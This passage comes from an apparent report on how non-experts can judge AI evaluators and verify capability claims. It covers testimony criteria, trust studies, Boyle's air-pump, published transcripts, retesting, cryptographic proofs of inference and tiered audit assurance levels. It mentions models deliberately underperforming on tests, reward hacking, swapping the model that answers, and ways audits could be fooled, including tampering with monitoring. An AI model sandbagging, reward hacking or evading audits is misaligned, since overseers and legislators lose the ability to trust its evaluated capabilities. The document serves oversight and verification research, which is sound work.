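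METR's claims about public models are the easiest to check. Kinniment and colleagues drew on tests of such models, so another group could test the same ones and report a different result. METR's claims about what happens inside Anthropic are much harder to check. Lorica summarises one as finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so readers can look back in November 2027 to see whether progress has sped up again. If it has, METR will look right. If it hasn't, METR may have missed a bottleneck, or Anthropic may have slowed down on purpose, as Amodei has urged the industry to do.

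Non-specialists can rarely check a claim that a model lacks an ability against later events. If nobody ever uses the model to make a weapon, that may be because it could not help, because its safeguards worked, or because nobody tried. An evaluator could therefore build a good record on claims that models have certain abilities while being poor at judging which abilities they lack, and those are the judgments a government most needs to rely on.

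### Anderson's criteria

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) thinks that ordinary citizens with a basic education and a web browser can judge scientific experts well enough. (This is not the Anderson who discussed Lackey's cases.) Her example is climate change, and her criteria are expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility.

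Anderson ranks expertise from lowest to highest: laypeople, scientists in other fields, active researchers in the field, and the field's leaders. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, past fraud, and misleading tactics such as cherry-picking data. Responsibility means being answerable to other people who know the subject. A scientist who avoids peer review, or who repeats a refuted claim without answering the refutations, is irresponsible even if they sincerely believe what they say. Anderson then has the citizen look for a consensus among the experts who meet these criteria.

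Responsibility is a useful addition to Goldman's list, because an evaluator can be skilled and honest and still never reply to a critic. The legislator can look for corrections, replies to objections, and statements of what would show the evaluator to be wrong. METR does reasonably well on these. Bot Mutiny reports that the November study listed reasons why the true acceleration might be higher or lower than METR's estimate. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR also made an admission that few organisations volunteer about their own work, which was that its practices would not withstand a developer who was trying to game the review.

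The rest of Anderson's scheme fits AI evaluation less well. Climate science has thousands of active researchers who publish in journals, and other people have surveyed their views. A closed model may have two or three outside testers, and nobody can look for a consensus among them if each tested something different. Anderson's ranking would also place many people who work for the developers among the leaders of the field, so her test of expertise would often favour people whom her test of honesty gives the citizen reason to doubt.

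### Levy's objection

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that criteria like these are useful but argues that applying them well takes expertise. A newcomer to a field lacks the background to know which journals are serious, which prizes matter and which disputes are real.

Anderson treats avoiding peer review as a bad sign, and in medicine it usually is. But AI researchers post unreviewed work all the time, so a legislator who followed the rule literally would mark down almost every evaluator, good or bad. Social ties are also hard for her to judge. Gyges argued that friendships like those between METR's staff and developers' staff would disqualify an accountant. To decide whether they should disqualify an AI evaluator, the legislator would need to know how many people without such ties could do the job.

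People who want to mislead can also imitate the signs of a trustworthy evaluator. In the early 2000s, the drug company Merck paid the publisher Elsevier to produce the *Australasian Journal of Bone and Joint Medicine*, which looked like an ordinary medical journal but mostly reprinted articles favourable to Merck's products. The journal did not disclose who had paid for it. A patient who had learned to look for journal articles would have done worse than one who asked a doctor.

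Levy thinks philosophers should work on making institutions deserve the trust that people already give them, instead of trying to turn novices into better judges of experts. The pollution audits in Gujarat support this. When the regulator changed who chose and paid the auditors, their reports became much more accurate without readers having to learn anything about auditors.

The best reply is that somebody has to build those institutions and notice when they go wrong. The legislator votes on evaluators' budgets and powers. If she cannot tell trustworthy evaluators from untrustworthy ones at all, she cannot carry out Levy's programme. She could ask experts which institutions to support, but then she has to decide which experts to trust.

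Levy's objection also applies to some criteria more than others. An evaluator can easily list its staff's doctorates on a web page, and readers need knowledge to interpret them. An evaluator takes a greater risk when it publishes a finding that embarrasses the company it relies on for access, and a legislator can recognise such a finding without technical training. A developer and a friendly evaluator could stage some mild criticism, but they would find it much harder to stage a run of correct predictions about models that other people later test.

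Levy is probably right that the legislator cannot use these lists to rank METR against AISI, or to tell which would be better at finding dangerous knowledge of biology. But the legislator can use them to rule out an evaluator that hides who pays it, never corrects a mistake and has never published anything its clients disliked. Ruling out such evaluators is much easier, and good institutions will still need somebody to do it.

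### How people decide in practice

While philosophers' lists describe what a careful reader could do, psychologists have studied how people actually judge experts. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, had people rate experts on pairs of opposite adjectives and found that the ratings fell into three groups, which were competence, integrity and benevolence. The first two match the skill and honesty that philosophers ask about. Benevolence is whether the expert seems to care about other people's interests, which is reasonable to want in a doctor but doesn't ensure that an evaluator runs a good test.

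People do not always think less of an expert who admits a fault. In a later experiment, *Disclose your flaws!* (2016), the same three psychologists had people read a scientist's blog post about a flawed study. Readers rated the scientist higher on integrity and benevolence when he pointed out the flaw himself than when another expert did. An evaluator that reports its own setup errors may therefore seem more honest and well-meaning than one that leaves others to find them.

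Evaluators and journalists may also worry that readers will distrust a number given with a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. A numerical range lowered trust in the number and its source only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. So the Associated Press could probably have printed "1.3 to 3" without losing much trust, and readers would have learned more from the range than from hearing that METR had caveats.

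Easy writing can make readers overconfident. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer and colleagues gave people either popular articles about health research or articles written for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgement, and were less inclined to think they needed an expert. A legislator who has read one clear news story about an AI model may likewise overestimate how well she understands the matter.

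Disclosing a conflict of interest works less well than one might hope. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

| What the adviser earned more for | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
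|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

When advisers knew that the estimators had been told about the conflict, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the warning had made exaggerating fair. The estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off. The advisers were students playing for small sums and had no reputation to protect, so evaluators who do have one may behave better. But a funding disclosure at the top of a report does not protect a reader who doesn't know how much to adjust for it.

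Experts can be too suspicious of industry funding. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of each trial and who had paid for it. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they also marked down industry-funded trials whatever their quality. Their odds of prescribing a drug were about half as high when industry had funded the trial as when the government had. Someone who discounted AI evaluations in the same way would dismiss good tests along with bad ones.

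Surveys suggest that Americans want someone other than the developers to test AI. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, report that 72% of American adults said independent experts should run safety tests on AI. Fewer chose the government or the companies themselves. Consistent with this, the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 62% of adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% said the same about companies developing and using it responsibly.

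"Independent experts" is a broad category, though. The people who chose it might have been thinking of a university laboratory, METR, or a consulting firm like Accenture that the developer pays directly.

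## What outsiders can check without inspecting the model

So far the legislator has judged evaluators by what she can learn about them. Sometimes she can also check part of the claim itself, or find someone who has, even though the developer won't give either of them access to the model. Seventeenth-century scientists faced much the same problem with a machine that few people could see.

### Boyle's air-pump

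In 1660 Robert Boyle published 43 experiments with an air-pump, which used a piston to draw air out of a glass globe. The pump was expensive, hard to operate and prone to leaks, and hardly any of Boyle's readers would ever use one. *Seeing and Believing* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) describes how he tried to convince them anyway.

Boyle performed experiments in front of witnesses, and for important experiments he gave their names and qualifications. Three mathematicians, John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren, watched the experiment he cared about most. The Royal Society often exhibited his air pump, and its rules called for witnesses to sign a register. Boyle compared relying on several witnesses to a murder trial, in which two equally credible witnesses can be enough to convict but one is not.

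He also published enough detail for others to repeat the work, but almost nobody managed it. More than eight years later he admitted that few had succeeded, and in the mid-1670s he still knew of very few who had.

Boyle's most powerful method was what Shapin and Schaffer call virtual witnessing. Shapin explains in *Pump and Circumstance* that Boyle's reports gave so much circumstantial detail that readers could picture an experiment they had not seen. Boyle added engravings of his own pump, including one that showed a dead mouse in the globe. He also reported failed experiments and admitted that the pump often leaked, which reassured readers that he was not hiding inconvenient results. But no report can include everything that might affect an experiment, so readers still depended on Boyle's choice of what to mention.

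The philosopher Thomas Hobbes objected in a dialogue of 1661, which Shapin and Schaffer discuss later in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*. He asked why only about fifty men could watch the experiments. He had the Society's defender concede that "the place where they meet is not public", and concluded that the place had a master who decided who came in. Hobbes also argued that every experiment relies on assumptions built into the apparatus, and that Boyle's leaking pump never emptied the globe.

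Hobbes was wrong about the globe, since the pump did remove most of the air. But his complaint about restricted access to the room was fair, and it applies even more to AI evaluation. The developer of a closed model decides who may test it, and outsiders cannot build a copy, whereas Boyle's readers could at least try to build their own pump. Hobbes's point about the apparatus also still applies. If the pump had leaked as badly as he thought, a hundred honest witnesses would all have seen the same misleading result, and several honest evaluators who test the same restricted model could likewise all be misled.

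### Published methods and transcripts

Today's equivalent of Boyle's detailed reports is a methods section with transcripts, which record the instructions a model received and what it did in response. Transcripts include details that a score leaves out. A security researcher who has never used the model can see whether it broke into the network or just found a password that somebody had left in a file by mistake. They can also see whether a failed run ended in a refusal. The legislator could send the transcripts to a university computer scientist and ask what they show.

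An outsider who reads published transcripts is still trusting the evaluator's choice of them. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, an evaluator that makes 500 attempts will have about five impressive transcripts to publish, all of them genuine. Publishing a random sample avoids this problem. If a fault in the scoring software affected 10% of 1,000 runs, someone who read 20 runs chosen at random from the 1,000 would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one affected run, though they would also have to recognise the fault.

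The evaluator could also publish a hash of the full set of transcripts on the day the tests end. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the string. Anyone who later receives the file can therefore tell whether it has changed since. The hash does not show that the evaluator recorded the runs honestly.

Evaluators have good reasons to hold some of this back. The transcript of a successful attack can teach a criminal how to repeat it, and published tasks may end up in the next model's training data, which would spoil them for later tests. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra may be right that careful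 readers of the report can interpret the findings about as well as METR's own staff, but they can't check the unpublished code for bugs.

### Outputs that anyone can verify

Anyone can check some outputs without knowing how the model produced them. Suppose a developer says its model can split numbers into prime factors, and publishes the result 8,633 = 89 × 97. A legislator can confirm the multiplication with a calculator, although finding the factors herself would have taken longer. Numbers used in cryptography have hundreds of digits, but checking their two factors still takes only one multiplication.

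Outsiders can check mathematical proofs in a similar way if the model writes them in a formal language such as Lean. Lean checks every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules, so mathematicians don't have to trust the developer, the model or a human referee. But someone still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because Lean doesn't check whether it matches the announcement in English. For example, a developer might announce a result about all whole numbers when a mistake in one definition means that the proof covers only the even ones.

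Software flaws are harder to check, because confirming one takes an expert with a copy of the program. But the expert doesn't need access to the AI model. The expert often works for the company that made the software, which has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes. An evaluator that has to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed can publish a hash of its description of the flaw, then release the description after the fix. Anyone can then confirm that the evaluator had written the description by the date it published the hash.

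Verifying a model's output removes most of the doubt about whether the result is real, but it reveals much less about the model. A proof can be valid even if a mathematician supplied the key idea, and a reported flaw can be serious even if the model also raised two hundred false alarms. Readers still need the evaluator's records or statements to learn how often the model succeeds, at what cost and with how much help.

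This kind of check also supports only claims that a model can do something, because no output could show that it can't. When a model finds no flaw, it may have missed one, or there may be none to find. Verifying outputs therefore reduces how often an evaluator credits a model with capabilities it lacks, but doesn't help the evaluator detect more of the capabilities the model has.

### Retesting after release

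Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it themselves, as Epoch AI did when it gave o3 the FrontierMath problems. A retest measures the product available to customers that day, which may differ from what the evaluator tested. The developer may since have trained the model further, added filters or changed the system prompt.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Between thorough assessments, software would monitor how the product behaves, and a major change, such as a new release, would trigger a new review.

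Two tests can also give different results by chance. Suppose an evaluator reported that a model solved 80% of 50 tasks, and an outsider later finds that it solves 70% of 50 other tasks of the same difficulty. If the model has not changed and its true success rate is 75%, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 10 percentage points about 30% of the time. This gap would be far too weak a basis for a journalist to accuse the developer of inflating its score.

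Outsiders can retest the public version of a model, and the result is most useful when the model does something the evaluator said it could not do. Safeguards cannot create an ability, so either the evaluator missed it or the developer improved the model afterwards. If the model fails at something the evaluator said it could do, filters or refusals in the public version could easily be the reason. Retesting is therefore better at exposing mistaken claims that a model lacks an ability than mistaken claims that it has one. The results help outsiders judge the evaluator's next report, but they come only after the model has been released.

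Developers could make retests more conclusive by keeping the version the evaluator tested available to approved researchers. An outsider who got a different result would then know that a change in the model was not the reason.

### A second evaluator, or a public body

A second evaluator with its own access can test the same version before release. This can catch mistakes that no reader would find in the first evaluator's report, such as a fault in its software. It can also make the first evaluator more careful. If someone rechecks a random 20% of an evaluator's reports, as happened in Gujarat, and the evaluator shades five reports over several years, the chance that at least one of the five comes up for checking is

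1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

Two evaluators of a closed model both need the developer's permission to test it, and the developer may show them the same incomplete records. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the strictest audits to use several teams that the developer does not choose and that share no data sources or methods. This would be hard to arrange today because there are so few capable evaluators.

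A public body can read evidence that the developer refuses to publish. The chair of the British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to allow this. The public would learn only the body's verdict, but even a short one could help. If a regulator read the redacted passages and said that METR had summarised them accurately, the legislator could stop worrying about that part of METR's work. She would still have to trust that the regulator was competent and willing to criticise a company the government may want to please.

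*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies.

One proposal is to have a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or to have an AI system summarise it for them. The AI summary seems riskier, because the auditors would have to trust whoever set up the system and because AI summaries of research have tended to leave out a finding's limitations.

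### Proof of which model answered

An outsider who sends a request to a closed model also has to trust the developer about which model replied. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a provider could pass the request to a cheaper model and still return a competent answer. Similarly, an evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get.

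In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues wrote that outsiders had to take developers' benchmark results at face value, and proposed a way to prove those results. A zkSNARK is a short mathematical proof that someone ran a computation correctly, and it can keep some of the inputs secret, such as a model's weights.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a small piece of data that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. When a user sends a request, the developer runs the model and computes a proof along with the reply. A program on the user's computer, called a verifier, then checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply.

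Such a system needs three properties:

- Completeness: the verifier accepts every honest proof.
- Soundness: nobody has more than a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept a false statement.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

Computing time has been the main obstacle. According to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, existing systems take hundreds of seconds per request for models with billions of parameters.

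In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference built with researchers from EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could be useful in consumer products and internal security, and could help people check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

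The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters that anyone can download. According to Pogorelec, committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Producing replies with proofs takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing them without, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

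At that speed, one chip could prove 1,000 answers of 1,024 tokens each in about two and a half hours, which is practical for a question-and-answer test. But a single hacking run can use 100 million tokens, as in AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, and one chip would need ten and a half days to prove it. Using many chips would shorten this, though a model larger than Maverick would probably take longer.

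FlashProve also shows how much a formal proof can leave to trust. The team wrote one verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. That verifier is slow, so users would normally run a faster C++ verifier, which agreed with the Lean one on every test proof. But the team does not promise that the system's description in the paper, its Lean protocol and its working code all match, and someone has to check the Lean statements by hand.

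No part of the program that produces the proofs has been formally verified. This is less worrying, because a bug in it might leak information or make honest proofs fail, but should not make a sound verifier accept a false proof.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a method that takes less computing power because it checks a sample of the computation instead of proving all of it. Sampling generally works well when cheating would change many of the steps that might be checked. If 5% of the steps were wrong, a checker that examined 100 random steps would find at least one wrong step more than 99% of the time. It would probably miss a change that affected only a few steps.

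Special hardware can also show what is running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes chips that sign a certificate stating which code is on the machine. An auditor compares the certificate with published fingerprints of the source code, and public logs let people check later what ran on a given day. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern processors and some AI chips already have the necessary features. Anyone who relies on a certificate has to trust the chip's maker and assume nobody has tampered with the hardware, which a purely mathematical proof doesn't require.

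Developers have their own reasons to want such proofs, which could reveal that an employee or an intruder had tampered with a model. The legislator may therefore see them in use before any law requires them.

A cryptographic proof or a certificate can show that a test was run on a particular model, but not that the test was good. Suppose a developer proves that its model answered 500 questions about dangerous viruses and got only 40 right. The questions may have had little to do with making a weapon, or the prompt may have been poor. The model may also have given wrong answers on purpose, which the proof would not reveal. The developer could even have tried 30 prompts and proved only the result it liked best.

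Proofs may be most useful when combined with a retest. If the evaluator records a commitment to the weights it tested, and customers later receive proofs that match it, a difference in results cannot be due to changed weights. Outsiders would then know to look for the cause in chance, the tasks, the scaffold or the filters.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* combines many of these checks into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whereas the Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues describe what an evaluator may use. An auditor can be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high AAL does not mean that the company is safe.

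| Level | How the auditors work | What they can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of queries, with heavy reliance on the company's statements | Abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with some access to internals, plus interviews and reruns of some company tests | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
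| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

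In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year with some investment. They were unsure about the two highest levels but thought both might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They also called the costs loose estimates.

The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The paper says an audit at this level cannot detect abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, so this conclusion should reassure the legislator only a little. If the same evaluation had produced a working attack, she could be fairly sure that the ability was real. A single label for the whole audit hides this difference, so she should ask what the audit could have missed whenever it reports finding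 nothing.

METR's November study of Anthropic had some features of an AAL-2 audit, since it lasted eleven weeks and included interviews and internal data. But METR worked mostly from Anthropic's records, and AAL-2 auditors should base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They should also confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the answers.

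Many of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more audits. But they say openly how much cheaper audits would miss, which makes their framework more credible.

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot give people well-founded trust in the most advanced AI systems, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and interpreting those details takes expertise. At AAL-3, an oversight body would read the auditors' unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. A legislator would then have much better grounds for believing the auditors' conclusion than she has now, but she still could not examine the evidence behind it.

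### How much of the evidence should be public

Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies' claims about risk are too vague to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people will lose control of AI. Cotra would therefore like outside evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do. Other scientists would have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but should have to rely on the evaluators' judgement on hard questions as little as possible.

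Boyle drew a similar line when he wrote confidently about what had happened in his experiments and tentatively about the causes.

Cotra's argument is about loss of control, but it also applies to capability claims. If METR published the transcripts behind its "likely unable" verdict on Mythos 5, another scientist could accept that the runs took place as described and still disagree about what they meant.

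Cotra thinks publication would also help companies learn from each other's safety work, bring in scientists who have less to gain than company employees from rapid progress, and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. The legislator could not reinterpret the evidence herself, but she could see whether qualified people had objected to the evaluator's interpretation. A lack of objections would reassure her only if some qualified people had examined the evidence.

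Companies may resist disclosure because competitors would read it too. Cotra wants companies to share practical details about how they train models to behave well and monitor them. Anthropic said it redacted METR's study to avoid accelerating other developers. These aims are compatible in principle, but a detailed account of how a company trains a safe model may also help a competitor train a more capable one.

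Honesty and judgement are also hard to separate in practice. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon roughly halved when METR excluded reward hacks. A reader who saw only the cleaned results would be relying on METR's judgement about what counts as cheating, and no one could question that judgement unless METR also published the excluded runs.

Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication*, argues that openness can destroy trust that people were right to have. Many people have a mistaken picture of how scientists work, so they may think something has gone wrong when they see ordinary scientific practice.

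In 2009, somebody leaked climate scientists' emails, one of which mentioned a "trick" for presenting data in a graph. Scientists often use the word for a clever technique, and several inquiries found no fraud, but many readers thought the scientists had cheated.

Tuning the setup on practice tasks and throwing out reward hacks make an AI evaluation more accurate, but someone who thinks a fair test means running the model once and writing down the score could easily see these steps as manipulation.

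John's argument gives evaluators a good reason to explain these practices rather than hide them. If an evaluator conceals sound but messy work to avoid misunderstanding, outsiders cannot tell it from an evaluator that conceals bad work. The legislator also needs her trust to depend on how good the evaluator is, and withholding information to keep her trust high would not achieve that.

In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen worries more about how openness affects experts. When experts have to justify their decisions to people outside their field, they may offer reasons that sound good but are not their real ones. They may also stop relying on expertise that outsiders cannot follow. Nguyen accepts that transparency can expose bias and corruption, but thinks it often harms expert work in the process.

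In the earlier example, biologists who worked with a model for weeks were much more likely to find a dangerous ability than a multiple-choice test was. The biologists may rely partly on years of laboratory experience that they cannot fully put into words, while anyone can understand a test score. If public pressure made the evaluator switch to the test, its reports would be easier to follow but much less informative.

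Cotra's proposal avoids some of this, because other scientists can follow reasoning that the general public cannot. The evaluator could publish the biologists' judgement with the transcripts and admit that the transcripts do not fully explain it. Another team of biologists could then read them and say whether they agree. But if the legislator's committee insisted on a reason it could follow for every conclusion, it would push the evaluator towards the multiple-choice test.
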